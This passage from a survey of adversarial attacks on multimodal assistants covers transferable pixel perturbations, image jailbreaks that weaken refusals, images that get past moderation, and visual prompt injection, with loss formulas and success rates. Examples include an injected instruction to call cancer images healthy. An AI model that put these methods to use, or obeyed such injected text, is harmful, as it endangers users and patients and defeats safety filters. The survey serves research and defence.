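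Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested how much the extra encoders help. M-Attack, a method from 2025, succeeded on 23% to 49% of images against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash when it used three encoders. With one small encoder it succeeded on 1% or 2%. (An attempt usually counts as a success if a judge model gives the assistant's description of the altered image at least about 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to its description of the target picture.)

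Running the attack for longer eventually stops helping. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the attack averaged 69.5% on six commercial models after 100 steps and 85.5% after 300, but 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. The tests used only 100 images per model, so the later dips may be chance, but the curve clearly flattens. Beyond some point, more steps only fit the image more tightly to the open encoders.

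### Why encoders agree with one another

CLIP's contrastive loss trains an encoder to group images by what people write about them. Those captions are the same whichever encoder is trained on them, so encoders trained on similar web data learn similar groupings. Their vectors aren't interchangeable, since the first number in one encoder's output has nothing to do with the first number in another's. But the encoders tend to place the same pictures close together, which may be enough for an attacker. If a pixel change moves the butterfly photo close to pictures of cats in bed in three encoders, it will probably do the same in a fourth.

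Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured this agreement with a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors that two encoders produce for the same images, one row per image, with each column shifted so that it averages zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and it is low if the encoders disagree about which images are alike.

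They used 1,000 COCO images to compare the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of the encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5. Some slightly earlier layers of the large CLIP encoder resembled InternVL3.5's layers more closely than its final layer did. Previous attacks had aligned only the final layer, so they didn't use information that might transfer better.

The comparison with InternVL3.5 is more informative, because LLaVA-1.6 already contains a CLIP encoder. But CKA measures how similarly encoders represent ordinary photos, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. Outsiders can't compute the score for GPT or Claude, so the best evidence that those models share structure with open encoders is that the attacks work on them.

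The attacks don't seem to depend on choosing a target image that already resembles the original. In Jia and colleagues' tests on commercial models, the two images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.475 when the attack succeeded and 0.466 when it failed.

### From AttackVLM to FOA-Attack

According to Yuan and colleagues, AttackVLM (2023) first showed that an image made to match a target picture on encoders such as CLIP could also deceive full assistants, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. But they found that AttackVLM and three other early methods (SSA-CWA, AdvDiffVLM and AnyAttack) each succeeded on at most one image in 100 against six closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

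In 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced M-Attack, which brought in the random crops and combined them with the three-encoder set. The title of their paper reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

FOA-Attack, also from 2025, added the patch vectors. M-Attack matches only the summary vector of each crop, which can capture the general subject but lose the parts. FOA-Attack sorts the patch vectors of each picture into a few clusters, which might correspond to bedding, fur and wall. If $g_i$ are the cluster centres of the altered image and $h_j$ those of the target, it adds the loss

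$$L_{\text{local}}=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(g_i,h_j)\big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of cluster $i$ that is paired with cluster $j$. An optimal transport algorithm finds the cheapest pairing that uses up every cluster on both sides. The gain was modest: in Jia and colleagues' tests on six commercial models, the average success rate was 34.8% for M-Attack and 39.7% for FOA-Attack.

### What the 2026 attacks added

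Zhao and colleagues' M-Attack-V2 averages over many crops at each step and can pull the image towards several similar target pictures at once. MPCAttack adds other kinds of encoders, including DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a coarse 56 × 56 version of the target and sharpen it in stages, so that the attack matches the overall scene before the details.

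In FRA-Attack, Yuan and colleagues weaken the gradient's finest-grained components before each step, arguing that these mostly reflect quirks of the open encoders. Across six models, this filtering raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 69.0%, but a much stronger filter lowered it to 53.5%.

O-Attack, which Nie and colleagues released in September 2026, changes the objective in several ways. It aligns a block of late layers instead of just the last one. It uses CLIP's text half too, pulling the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the original. It also switches off random parts of the encoders at each step, which in effect turns three encoders into a large number of slightly different ones. Finally, it penalises disagreement. If $r$ stands for the alignment scores across encoders and crops, the loss has the form

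$$L=-\operatorname{mean}(r)+\lambda\operatorname{var}(r)$$

Suppose one candidate image scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three encoders and another scores 0.7 on all three. Both average 0.7, but the variances are 0.08 and 0, so O-Attack favors the second. An image that fails to fool some of the known encoders is less likely to fool an unknown one.

On six commercial models, the full O-Attack averaged 81.4%, compared with 64.2% without captions and 71.2% without the random switching-off. M-Attack reached 39.7% with the same three encoders, while O-Attack averaged 60.0% with only one of them, so most of the improvement came from using the encoders better.

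Jia and colleagues followed in October with IAU-FOA, an extension of FOA-Attack. At each step it attacks darker, brighter and tinted copies of the image as well, so the result depends less on exact colours. It also relaxes the cluster pairing, because a patch of plain background may have no sensible partner in the target. Without the recoloured copies, the average on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%, whereas restoring strict pairing lowered it by only about four points.

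Another October method, VISTA, concentrates the pixel changes in the parts of a photo that most affect an assistant's description of it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, find these parts by covering areas of the image and seeing how much the description changes. The assistant can be an open one or the commercial target itself, which takes 121 queries per image.

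These attacks don't need much hardware. O-Attack takes about four minutes per image on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and a faster version that averages 71.7% takes under 90 seconds.

### Success rates on commercial models

Three groups tested overlapping sets of attacks on GPT-5.4, all at 16/255 and with a threshold of 0.5.

| Attack | Nie and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
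|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29.1% | 21.9% | 23.4% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 29.6% | 27.3% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 46.5% | 38.3% | 37.9% |
| MPCAttack | 43.5% | 39.0% | not tested |
| FRA-Attack | not tested | not tested | 44.5% |
| IAU-FOA | not tested | 67.2% | not tested |
| O-Attack | 77.2% | not tested | not tested |

M-Attack's success rate of 22% to 29% is far below the 90% in its paper's title. A stricter definition of success can't explain the whole drop, because Yuan and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.3 and M-Attack still reached only 55.4%. OpenAI's newer models seem harder to deceive with M-Attack, but newer attacks have more than offset that added resistance.

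Nie and colleagues and Jia and colleagues each found that their own attack scored highest, but neither group tested the other's. The ten-point gap between O-Attack and IAU-FOA doesn't establish which is better. For the four attacks that both groups ran, Nie and colleagues' figures are 4 to 8 points higher than Jia and colleagues', so much of the gap may come from differences in test set-up.

Across ten commercial models, O-Attack averaged 77.1%, with a low of 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 and a high of 85.7% on Grok. "Commercial" is used loosely, since Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5 have public weights, although the researchers reached them through an online service. These open-weight models didn't inflate the average, because O-Attack reached at least 77% on each of the closed models: GPT, Claude, Grok and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most resistant model in the whole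 study was ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, at 49.2%.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer models with 1,000 image pairs each. The table compares them with the previous versions from the same companies.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
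| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

All three attacks succeeded less often on the newer GPT and Claude models and slightly more often on the newer Gemini. The GPT-5.6 models resist the older attacks fairly well, but IAU-FOA still deceives them more than half the time.

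### What counts as a success

To score an attempt, researchers ask the target assistant to describe both the altered image and the target picture. A judge, usually GPT-4o, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and is instructed to concentrate on the main subject and ignore fine details. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or lack some details, and a score of 0.9 or above means they are nearly the same in meaning.

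Yuan and colleagues reported FRA-Attack's results at four thresholds:

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |

So the same images and answers from GPT-5.4 can produce a reported rate of 75% or 4%. Across all the closed models in the study, including versions with extra reasoning, the rate at 0.9 ranged from 3.3% to 15.0%.

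The success rates at the 0.9 threshold probably understate the danger, because even two accurate descriptions of the same photo differ in wording and emphasis, and some pairs would score below 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 seems reasonable for judging whether the assistant got the gist of the wrong picture. Accidental matches are rare at that threshold, since the early attacks score 0% or 1% there on closed models.

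At 0.3, accidental credit is a bigger concern. The early attacks score up to 9% on the closed models but, strangely, 54% to 68% on Google's open Gemma 3. At 0.9, they still score 4% to 10% on Gemma 3, about the same as FRA-Attack. Gemma's descriptions must be earning some points for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use a threshold of 0.3. They checked the judge against people on 300 samples and found 93.7% agreement, so the judge seems sound at that threshold. Their comparison with older attacks is harder to accept. They report success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 9% for M-Attack, 64% for VISTA without querying Claude, and 70% for VISTA with queries. Yuan and colleagues measured M-Attack at 77.0% on the same model and threshold, and three groups measured it at about 42% with the stricter threshold of 0.5. VISTA's large advantage on Claude may therefore be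 due in large part to an unusually weak run of M-Attack.

Counting keywords instead of using the judge's similarity score can change how attacks rank. On GPT-5, VISTA with queries reached 97% by the judge's score and M-Attack reached 96%. But M-Attack got at least two of the target's three keywords into the description 63% of the time, and VISTA only 39%.

The descriptions often mix the original image with the target. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the original photo shows a motorboat and the target shows sheep in a field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. The judge is instructed not to mark down extra information that doesn't contradict the target, so this description could well pass. It would be enough for an attacker who wants to confuse a photo-sorting program, but not for one who needs the assistant to report a particular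 product or read out a particular link.

### Other questions, more reasoning and smaller changes

Most tests use a single generic request, such as "Describe this image". Nie and colleagues also asked questions from VQAv2 about the original photos. O-Attack reduced average accuracy on six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%, so it also works when the user asks for something other than a description. M-Attack reduced accuracy to 29.3%, although it had steered only 39.7% of descriptions to the target on the same models. Many of the M-Attack images that miss their target probably still cause wrong answers.

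Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found that more reasoning didn't reliably help the models resist attacks. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high effort, a difference that could be chance if they used 100 images, as the round figures suggest. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning changed FRA-Attack's results by less than three points in either direction on three models. They attribute this to the attack corrupting what the model sees before reasoning starts, since more thinking can't recover details that the encoder has already lost.

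The size of the changes these attacks need is a more serious limit. Nearly all the figures above are for a budget of 16/255, at which the changes often show as grain. At that budget, O-Attack changes the average colour value by about 9 levels out of 255. Its average success rate on six models falls from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 8/255 it deceives Kimi K2.5 25% of the time and GPT-5.4 52% of the time. M-Attack's success rate at 8/255 is 12.2%. FRA-Attack's average on three closed models is 60.0% at 16/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

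An attacker with LLaVA's weights can make it output an exact sentence at 2/255. Without the weights, an attacker currently needs several times that budget just to convey the gist of a picture. Some assistants notice the damage as well. Seed 2.0 called one of O-Attack's images distorted and glitched, but went on to describe the boats in the target picture anyway. (The section on defending against altered images covers filters that try to remove such changes.)

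### Unsafe images that pass moderation

Grain matters much less to someone who wants to get a forbidden image past an automated moderator, because the people who view it afterwards will still see what it shows and may not care about its quality.

Nie and colleagues tested this with UnsafeBench, a collection of images for evaluating moderation systems. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether each image contained a specified kind of unsafe content: illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models also justified their answers with innocent descriptions, such as people walking near a wall for one violent scene.

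This result doesn't depend on a similarity threshold, since the moderator either flags the image or doesn't. The attack is also easier than steering a description, because any harmless reading will do. However, the test used general assistants with a moderation prompt. It didn't measure how an altered image would fare against the combination of specialised classifiers, lists of known images and human reviewers that a large platform may use. The figures are alarming for a small service that relies on one assistant to screen uploads. The next section covers the separate problem of getting an assistant to drop its own refusals.

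### One pattern for many images

All the attacks above compute a new set of changes for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern $\delta$ that an attacker can add to any image. To find one, the attacker averages the objective over a collection of photos $x_1, \dots, x_K$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_m(x_k+\delta),\,f_m(t)\big)\Big]$$

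The search takes a lot of computation, but the attacker runs it once and can then add the resulting pattern to thousands of images. But the pattern can't exploit anything particular to one photo. A perfect search on each image separately would do at least as well on the open encoders, because the universal pattern is one of the permitted changes to each image.

X-Transfer (Huang et al., 2025) makes universal patterns for CLIP models, meaning that the same pattern can be added to any image. At each step, it selects a few encoders from a large pool of open ones, which exposes the pattern to a wider variety of encoders without having to run the whole pool each time. The success rates of O-Attack and IAU-FOA can't be assumed to hold for universal patterns, because those attacks tailor each change to a specific image.

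AnyAttack trains a network to generate the changes to an image directly, so the attacker doesn't need a new search for every image. It has mostly failed on commercial models, with average success rates of 2.1% in Nie and colleagues' tests and 0.6% in Jia and colleagues'. For now, reliably deceiving a commercial assistant still takes a few minutes of computing per image.

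## Altered images that weaken an assistant's refusals

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. An altered image can make an assistant answer them anyway, which researchers call a jailbreak. The attacker is usually the user, who uploads the image with a forbidden request. Since the image doesn't need to deceive anyone, the attacker can alter it as much as they like, even if it becomes visibly grainy.

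### Why an image can undo safety training

Language models learn to refuse mostly from written examples, which reach the model as vectors that stand for tokens. Vicuna has about 32,000 tokens, each with one fixed vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a written request can use only those vectors. The projector's output isn't limited to them. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels to give the language model inputs that no text could produce and that its refusal training didn't cover.

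*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares this kind of attack to prompt tuning, a legitimate technique in which developers adjust the vectors in a model's input without changing its weights. Prompt tuning can change a model's behaviour about as much as retraining it, and an attacker can use an image for the same purpose.

Open assistants also tend to have little safety training to undo. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 families of open assistants, including LLaVA-1.5, none of which had safety training after developers added the vision encoder. Some started from a language model that had learned to refuse, but further training can weaken refusals even when all the new examples are harmless.

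*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image to harmless and harmful requests clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of 22 model settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. When the image came after the request, the model's internal states for the request stayed the same, but its refusals still changed. The image was therefore affecting the decision to answer, not how the model read the request. A fair test of a jailbreak image has to include the same requests with an ordinary image, and some studies don't.

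### One image for many requests

Qi and colleagues started with 66 hateful sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general. They used PGD to find an image that made MiniGPT-4, an open assistant built on Vicuna, more likely to produce those sentences. They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests, took ten answers to each, and checked by hand whether the model had complied.

| Input added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
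|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered image, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Surprisingly, the image made the model more likely to help with disinformation and crime (the middle two columns), even though none of the 66 sentences was about either. The image seems to have weakened refusals in general instead of just teaching the model to repeat hateful sentences.

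MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests in those two columns when given an ordinary photo, so Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had much more thorough safety training. This time they measured how often the model continued a provocative piece of text with something toxic, and the attack raised that share from 9.2% to 52.3%.

The optimised text took up as much of the model's input as the image and required about 12 times as much computing, but it was less effective. Qi and colleagues warn that better methods of searching for text could narrow the gap. (Carlini and colleagues' comparison of text and image attacks comes in a later section.)

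Some of the effect carried over to other models. An image made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of LLaVA's continuations that were toxic from 9.2% to 17.9%, and one made on InstructBLIP, another assistant built on Vicuna, raised it to 20.6%. But each figure is for the most effective of four images, and a toxic continuation isn't the same as a useful answer to a harmful request.

### Whether the images work on other models

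Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an answer as harmful only if it would also help the user, and had Claude 3 Opus score the answers. They tested more than 40 open assistants, attacking 30 of them one at a time. Each image worked only on the model it was made for, and failed even on models that shared its vision encoder or language model.

Images made by attacking eight assistants at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group. In the attacks described in the previous section, by contrast, using three encoders instead of one greatly improved the results on commercial models.

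The images did transfer between nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four assistants with the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna language model and initial projector weights. One was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the others on that data plus more. An image made using the first model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the first model. An image made using eight models closely related to a target raised the target's score close to the maximum.

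One closely related model resisted even the group of eight. Its developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model, as LLaVA's developers do, while the other models had only the joint stage. This suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on exactly how the projector converts image vectors.

Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that their jailbreak images transferred to other models, including LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this. Niu and colleagues counted any answer as a success unless it began with a phrase from a list of refusals, so nonsense would count. They also didn't report how often the models complied without the altered image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from one of the published examples without an image, it produced nearly the same answer. These objections seem strong enough to set the earlier result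 aside.

### UltraBreak and overfitting

In February 2026, Cui, Li and colleagues introduced UltraBreak in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. (This is a different Cui from the one who studied specific questions.) UltraBreak's images transfer to other models much better than earlier ones, which the researchers argue overfit to quirks of the model they were made on. UltraBreak shifts, rotates and resizes the image at random during the search, and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording.

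The attack also rewords each request to encourage the model to comply. The table shows the effects of the image and the rewording separately on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. Cui and colleagues made the image using Qwen2-VL-7B, so all four models are black-box targets.

| Target | Plain request | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request with UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|
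| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the new wording accounts for nearly all of the 92.9%, so that figure isn't evidence that the image transfers. On the other three models, the image makes a large difference. A blank picture might have had some effect too, but it probably wouldn't explain the gap. When Cui and colleagues removed the random shifts and the smoothness penalty, the resulting image reached only 27.7%, 2.3% and 9.4% on those three models.

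The attack produced some substantive harmful answers, not just nonsense that avoided a refusal. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, Qwen-VL-Chat averaged 0.55, up from 0.02 without the attack. Qwen2.5-VL and GLM averaged only 0.27 and 0.19, so much of what they produced was probably of little use to a criminal.

UltraBreak's success is consistent with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues, who said they weren't claiming such attacks were impossible. Cui and colleagues also reproduced the earlier failures. With Qi and colleagues' method, they got an average success rate of 5.6% on five black-box models, compared with 6.0% for no attack. A later method, UMK, which optimises text and image together, reached 70% on the model used to make the image and 5.2% on the others.

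UltraBreak restricts the search for an adversarial image, a remedy that Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed. They estimated that a short adversarial text has at most about $10^{100}$ possible versions, while their images had around $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so much freedom, a search can easily find an image that works on eight models for unrelated reasons.

UltraBreak raised the success rate on three small commercial models, from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. On two larger models, the rate rose only from 24% to 26% for GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the figures for the larger models are even numbers, which suggests a test of about 50 requests, so the gain on GPT-5 may be a single answer. Cui and colleagues think their 7-billion-parameter surrogate was too small, because larger surrogates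 gave better transfer in their tests on open models. They didn't have the computing power to try one comparable in size to the larger commercial models.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, but attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models arrange those representations in similar ways.

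They illustrate this with a network that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal vector for input $x$ and $w$ turns that vector into a score. A second network can compute exactly the same function with its internal vectors rotated by a matrix $Q$:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

Any change to $x$ affects both networks equally, because their outputs always match. But suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal vector. The first network's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If the attacker chose the best $\delta$ for the first network and $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the effect on the second is on average smaller by a factor of about

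$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.012, so roughly 1% of the effect remains, and half the time it pushes the score in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image behaves like $\delta$, because text is the native input of the language model inside an assistant and the image disturbs the model's internal vectors. To test this, they optimised strings of text against pairs of open assistants from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, then tried the strings on 14 others. The text transferred, but its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target.

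Gupta and colleagues also compared the vectors that different assistants produce for the same photos. After the projector, no two assistants had similar vectors. By the last layer of the language model, assistants that shared the same model had very similar ones. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that go into the language model, the attack transferred. They conclude that the projector stops jailbreak images from working on other assistants.

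This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' results well, especially the finding that a closely related model resisted the attack because its projector had been trained differently. It fits UltraBreak less well, because that image worked on assistants from separate families, whose projectors would be unlikely to match by chance. The attacks in the previous section are also a difficulty, since they too change pixels and often fool commercial models.

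This explanation is probably too broad, because pixels are an input to the assistant as a whole, even if the language model never receives them directly. An image can transfer between assistants if it works through something that many of them recognise, such as a cat, a letter or a simple shape, but it tends not to if it works only through the vectors that one projector produces. Text-like patterns appeared in UltraBreak's images once the search included random shifts and rotations, which supports this reading. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns work across models because developers train most assistants to read text in images, but they didn't test this directly, for example by erasing the patterns.

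Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that they studied only assistants with a separate encoder and projector. Jailbreak images have also failed to transfer between versions of Chameleon, a Meta model without this design, so the projector can't explain those failures.

### Success rates on recent commercial models

In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (June 2026) released 47,524 ready-made attacks, each with an image and a text prompt. They made the attacks using open models and then tested about 1,100 of each type on commercial models, so all the figures below are for black-box transfer. Only the first column involves optimised pixel changes.

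| Model | BAP: altered photo and reworded request | IDEATOR: generated picture and conversation | MML: disguised text in an image | FC Attack: flowchart | CS-DJ: grid of pictures and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9% | 30.5% | 76.0% | 61.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 37.8% | 84.6% | 71.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 56.2% | 70.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 32.6% | 2.8% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
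| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.7% | 26.1% | 14.6% | 67.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 52.6% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 66.2% |

BAP's 49.1% on GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that pixel changes now transfer to the largest models, because the altered pixels may have contributed little or nothing to it. BAP also rewrites each request to hide its purpose, in up to five attempts, and Gallivanone and colleagues don't report how the models responded to the rewritten text alone or with the original photo. UltraBreak's results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 make it more likely that the pixels had little or no effect.

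The success rates also include partial compliance. Gallivanone and colleagues, who used an automated judge, note that recent models rarely answer a harmful request directly and completely. More often, they include some harmful content in a longer, mostly harmless answer. Empty responses counted as failed attacks. The Claude models returned far more of these than the GPT models, probably because of separate content filters, which makes it hard to compare the models' own refusals.

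Newer versions weren't consistently safer. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MML's success rate fell from 56.2% to 2.8%, while BAP's rose from 7.9% to 43.6%. Success rates also varied widely by subject. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, MML succeeded on 0.9% of requests about privacy violations and 93.7% of those in a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice. Cui and colleagues left those three kinds of advice out of one of their main tests because models can reasonably differ in whether they treat such answers as harmful.

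CS-DJ had the highest success rate on five of the six models and came a close second on GPT-5.5. It splits a request into less obviously harmful parts, writes them into separate pictures, and mixes these with unrelated photos. The attack only requires an assistant that can read text in images, so it doesn't need imperceptible changes to pixels.

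## Written instructions inside images, and assistants that act on them

Several jailbreaks in the previous section depend on the assistant's ability to read text in pictures. A stranger can use this ability against the user by putting words in an image that the assistant will process. The attacker doesn't need gradients, a surrogate model or access to the target's weights.

### Why a label can outweigh the object

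In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls this a typographic attack. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, notes that anyone with pen and paper can carry it out.

Goh and colleagues had found that some neurons in CLIP respond to a concept in any form. One responds to photos of spiders, to drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. A simple classifier built on these neurons gives category $c$ the score

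$$s_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, h_k(x)$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the response of neuron $k$ to image $x$, and $w_{ck}$ is the weight of that neuron for the category. One pared-down version used only three neurons per category on average. If a neuron with a large weight for "piggy bank" also responds to dollar signs, writing dollar signs across a photo of a dog raises the score just as a real piggy bank would. The sum contains no information about why the neuron responded.

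Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, changing 7% to 8% of the pixels. When the word was "trash", CLIP classified 95.4% of the photos as waste containers. It classified 62.2% as great white sharks when the word was "shark", 46.5% as Siamese cats when it was "meow", and 36.4% as piggy banks when the text was dollar signs. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

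CLIP learned to read as a side effect of its training. The contrastive loss rewards anything that helps the model pick the right caption, and web captions often repeat words visible in the image. If a bakery photo's caption is the bakery's name, reading the sign identifies the right caption, while recognising bread only narrows the choice to captions about bread. CLIP's reading ability reflects its training data, which was mostly English. Goh and colleagues found no case in which it understood a word in a non-Latin script, although it could often recognise the script.

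### Misspellings and logos

Text can mislead a model without exactly naming the wrong category. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) extracted 87,000 logos and scraps of text from a public collection of web images. They pasted these onto other photos at a tenth of the photo's size and kept the ones that most often changed the model's answer. The misspelling "senors" made models more likely to classify a person as a senior, as did some medical symbols.

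The attacks succeeded up to 90% of the time, and close to 100% in some cases when text and logos appeared together. Text was the most effective and logos without text were the least. A pasted logo could cause an error by covering something important, so Qraitem and colleagues counted only photos that the model still classified correctly with that area blanked out. But two of their five tasks, gender and smiling, had only two possible answers, which makes a wrong answer easier to produce than in an open-ended description.

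CLIP was the model most vulnerable to text in images, and LLaVA and SigLIP were moderately less vulnerable. Larger CLIP encoders were more vulnerable than smaller ones, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to their better reading. An encoder trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered dataset, did only slightly better than one trained on unfiltered web data. This small difference is unsurprising if the filter favours captions that match their images, because a caption that repeats the words on a sign matches very well.

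### From a wrong label to an obeyed order

A typographic attack uses text in an image to make the model misidentify what the image shows. In a visual prompt injection, the text is an instruction, and the assistant follows it as if the user had written it. Jain and colleagues place 14 of their 65 studies in the wider category of attacks on how models follow instructions.

LLaVA's design helps explain why this works. Its language model processes the image vectors and the user's question with the same weights, so only training can make it treat a command written in the image differently from one typed by the user.

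*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection on medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, with three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photography. The researchers asked four commercial models to describe each image, and added an instruction to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. They put the instruction in the user's text, in the image itself or in an earlier image. When it was in an image, they tried large, faint and tiny lettering.

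| Model | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate is roughly the increase in missed cancers. It combines results from all three positions, so it doesn't measure text in images alone. Instructions in an earlier image did less harm overall. Even without an attack, the models missed many cancers, although the researchers had picked images with highly suspicious lesions. A hospital would therefore have been unwise to rely on these models anyway.

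These models date from 2024, but somewhat newer ones have the same weakness. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests on 100 clips of surgical video. With misleading text on screen throughout the clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high and from 70% to 16% for Qwen2.5-VL.

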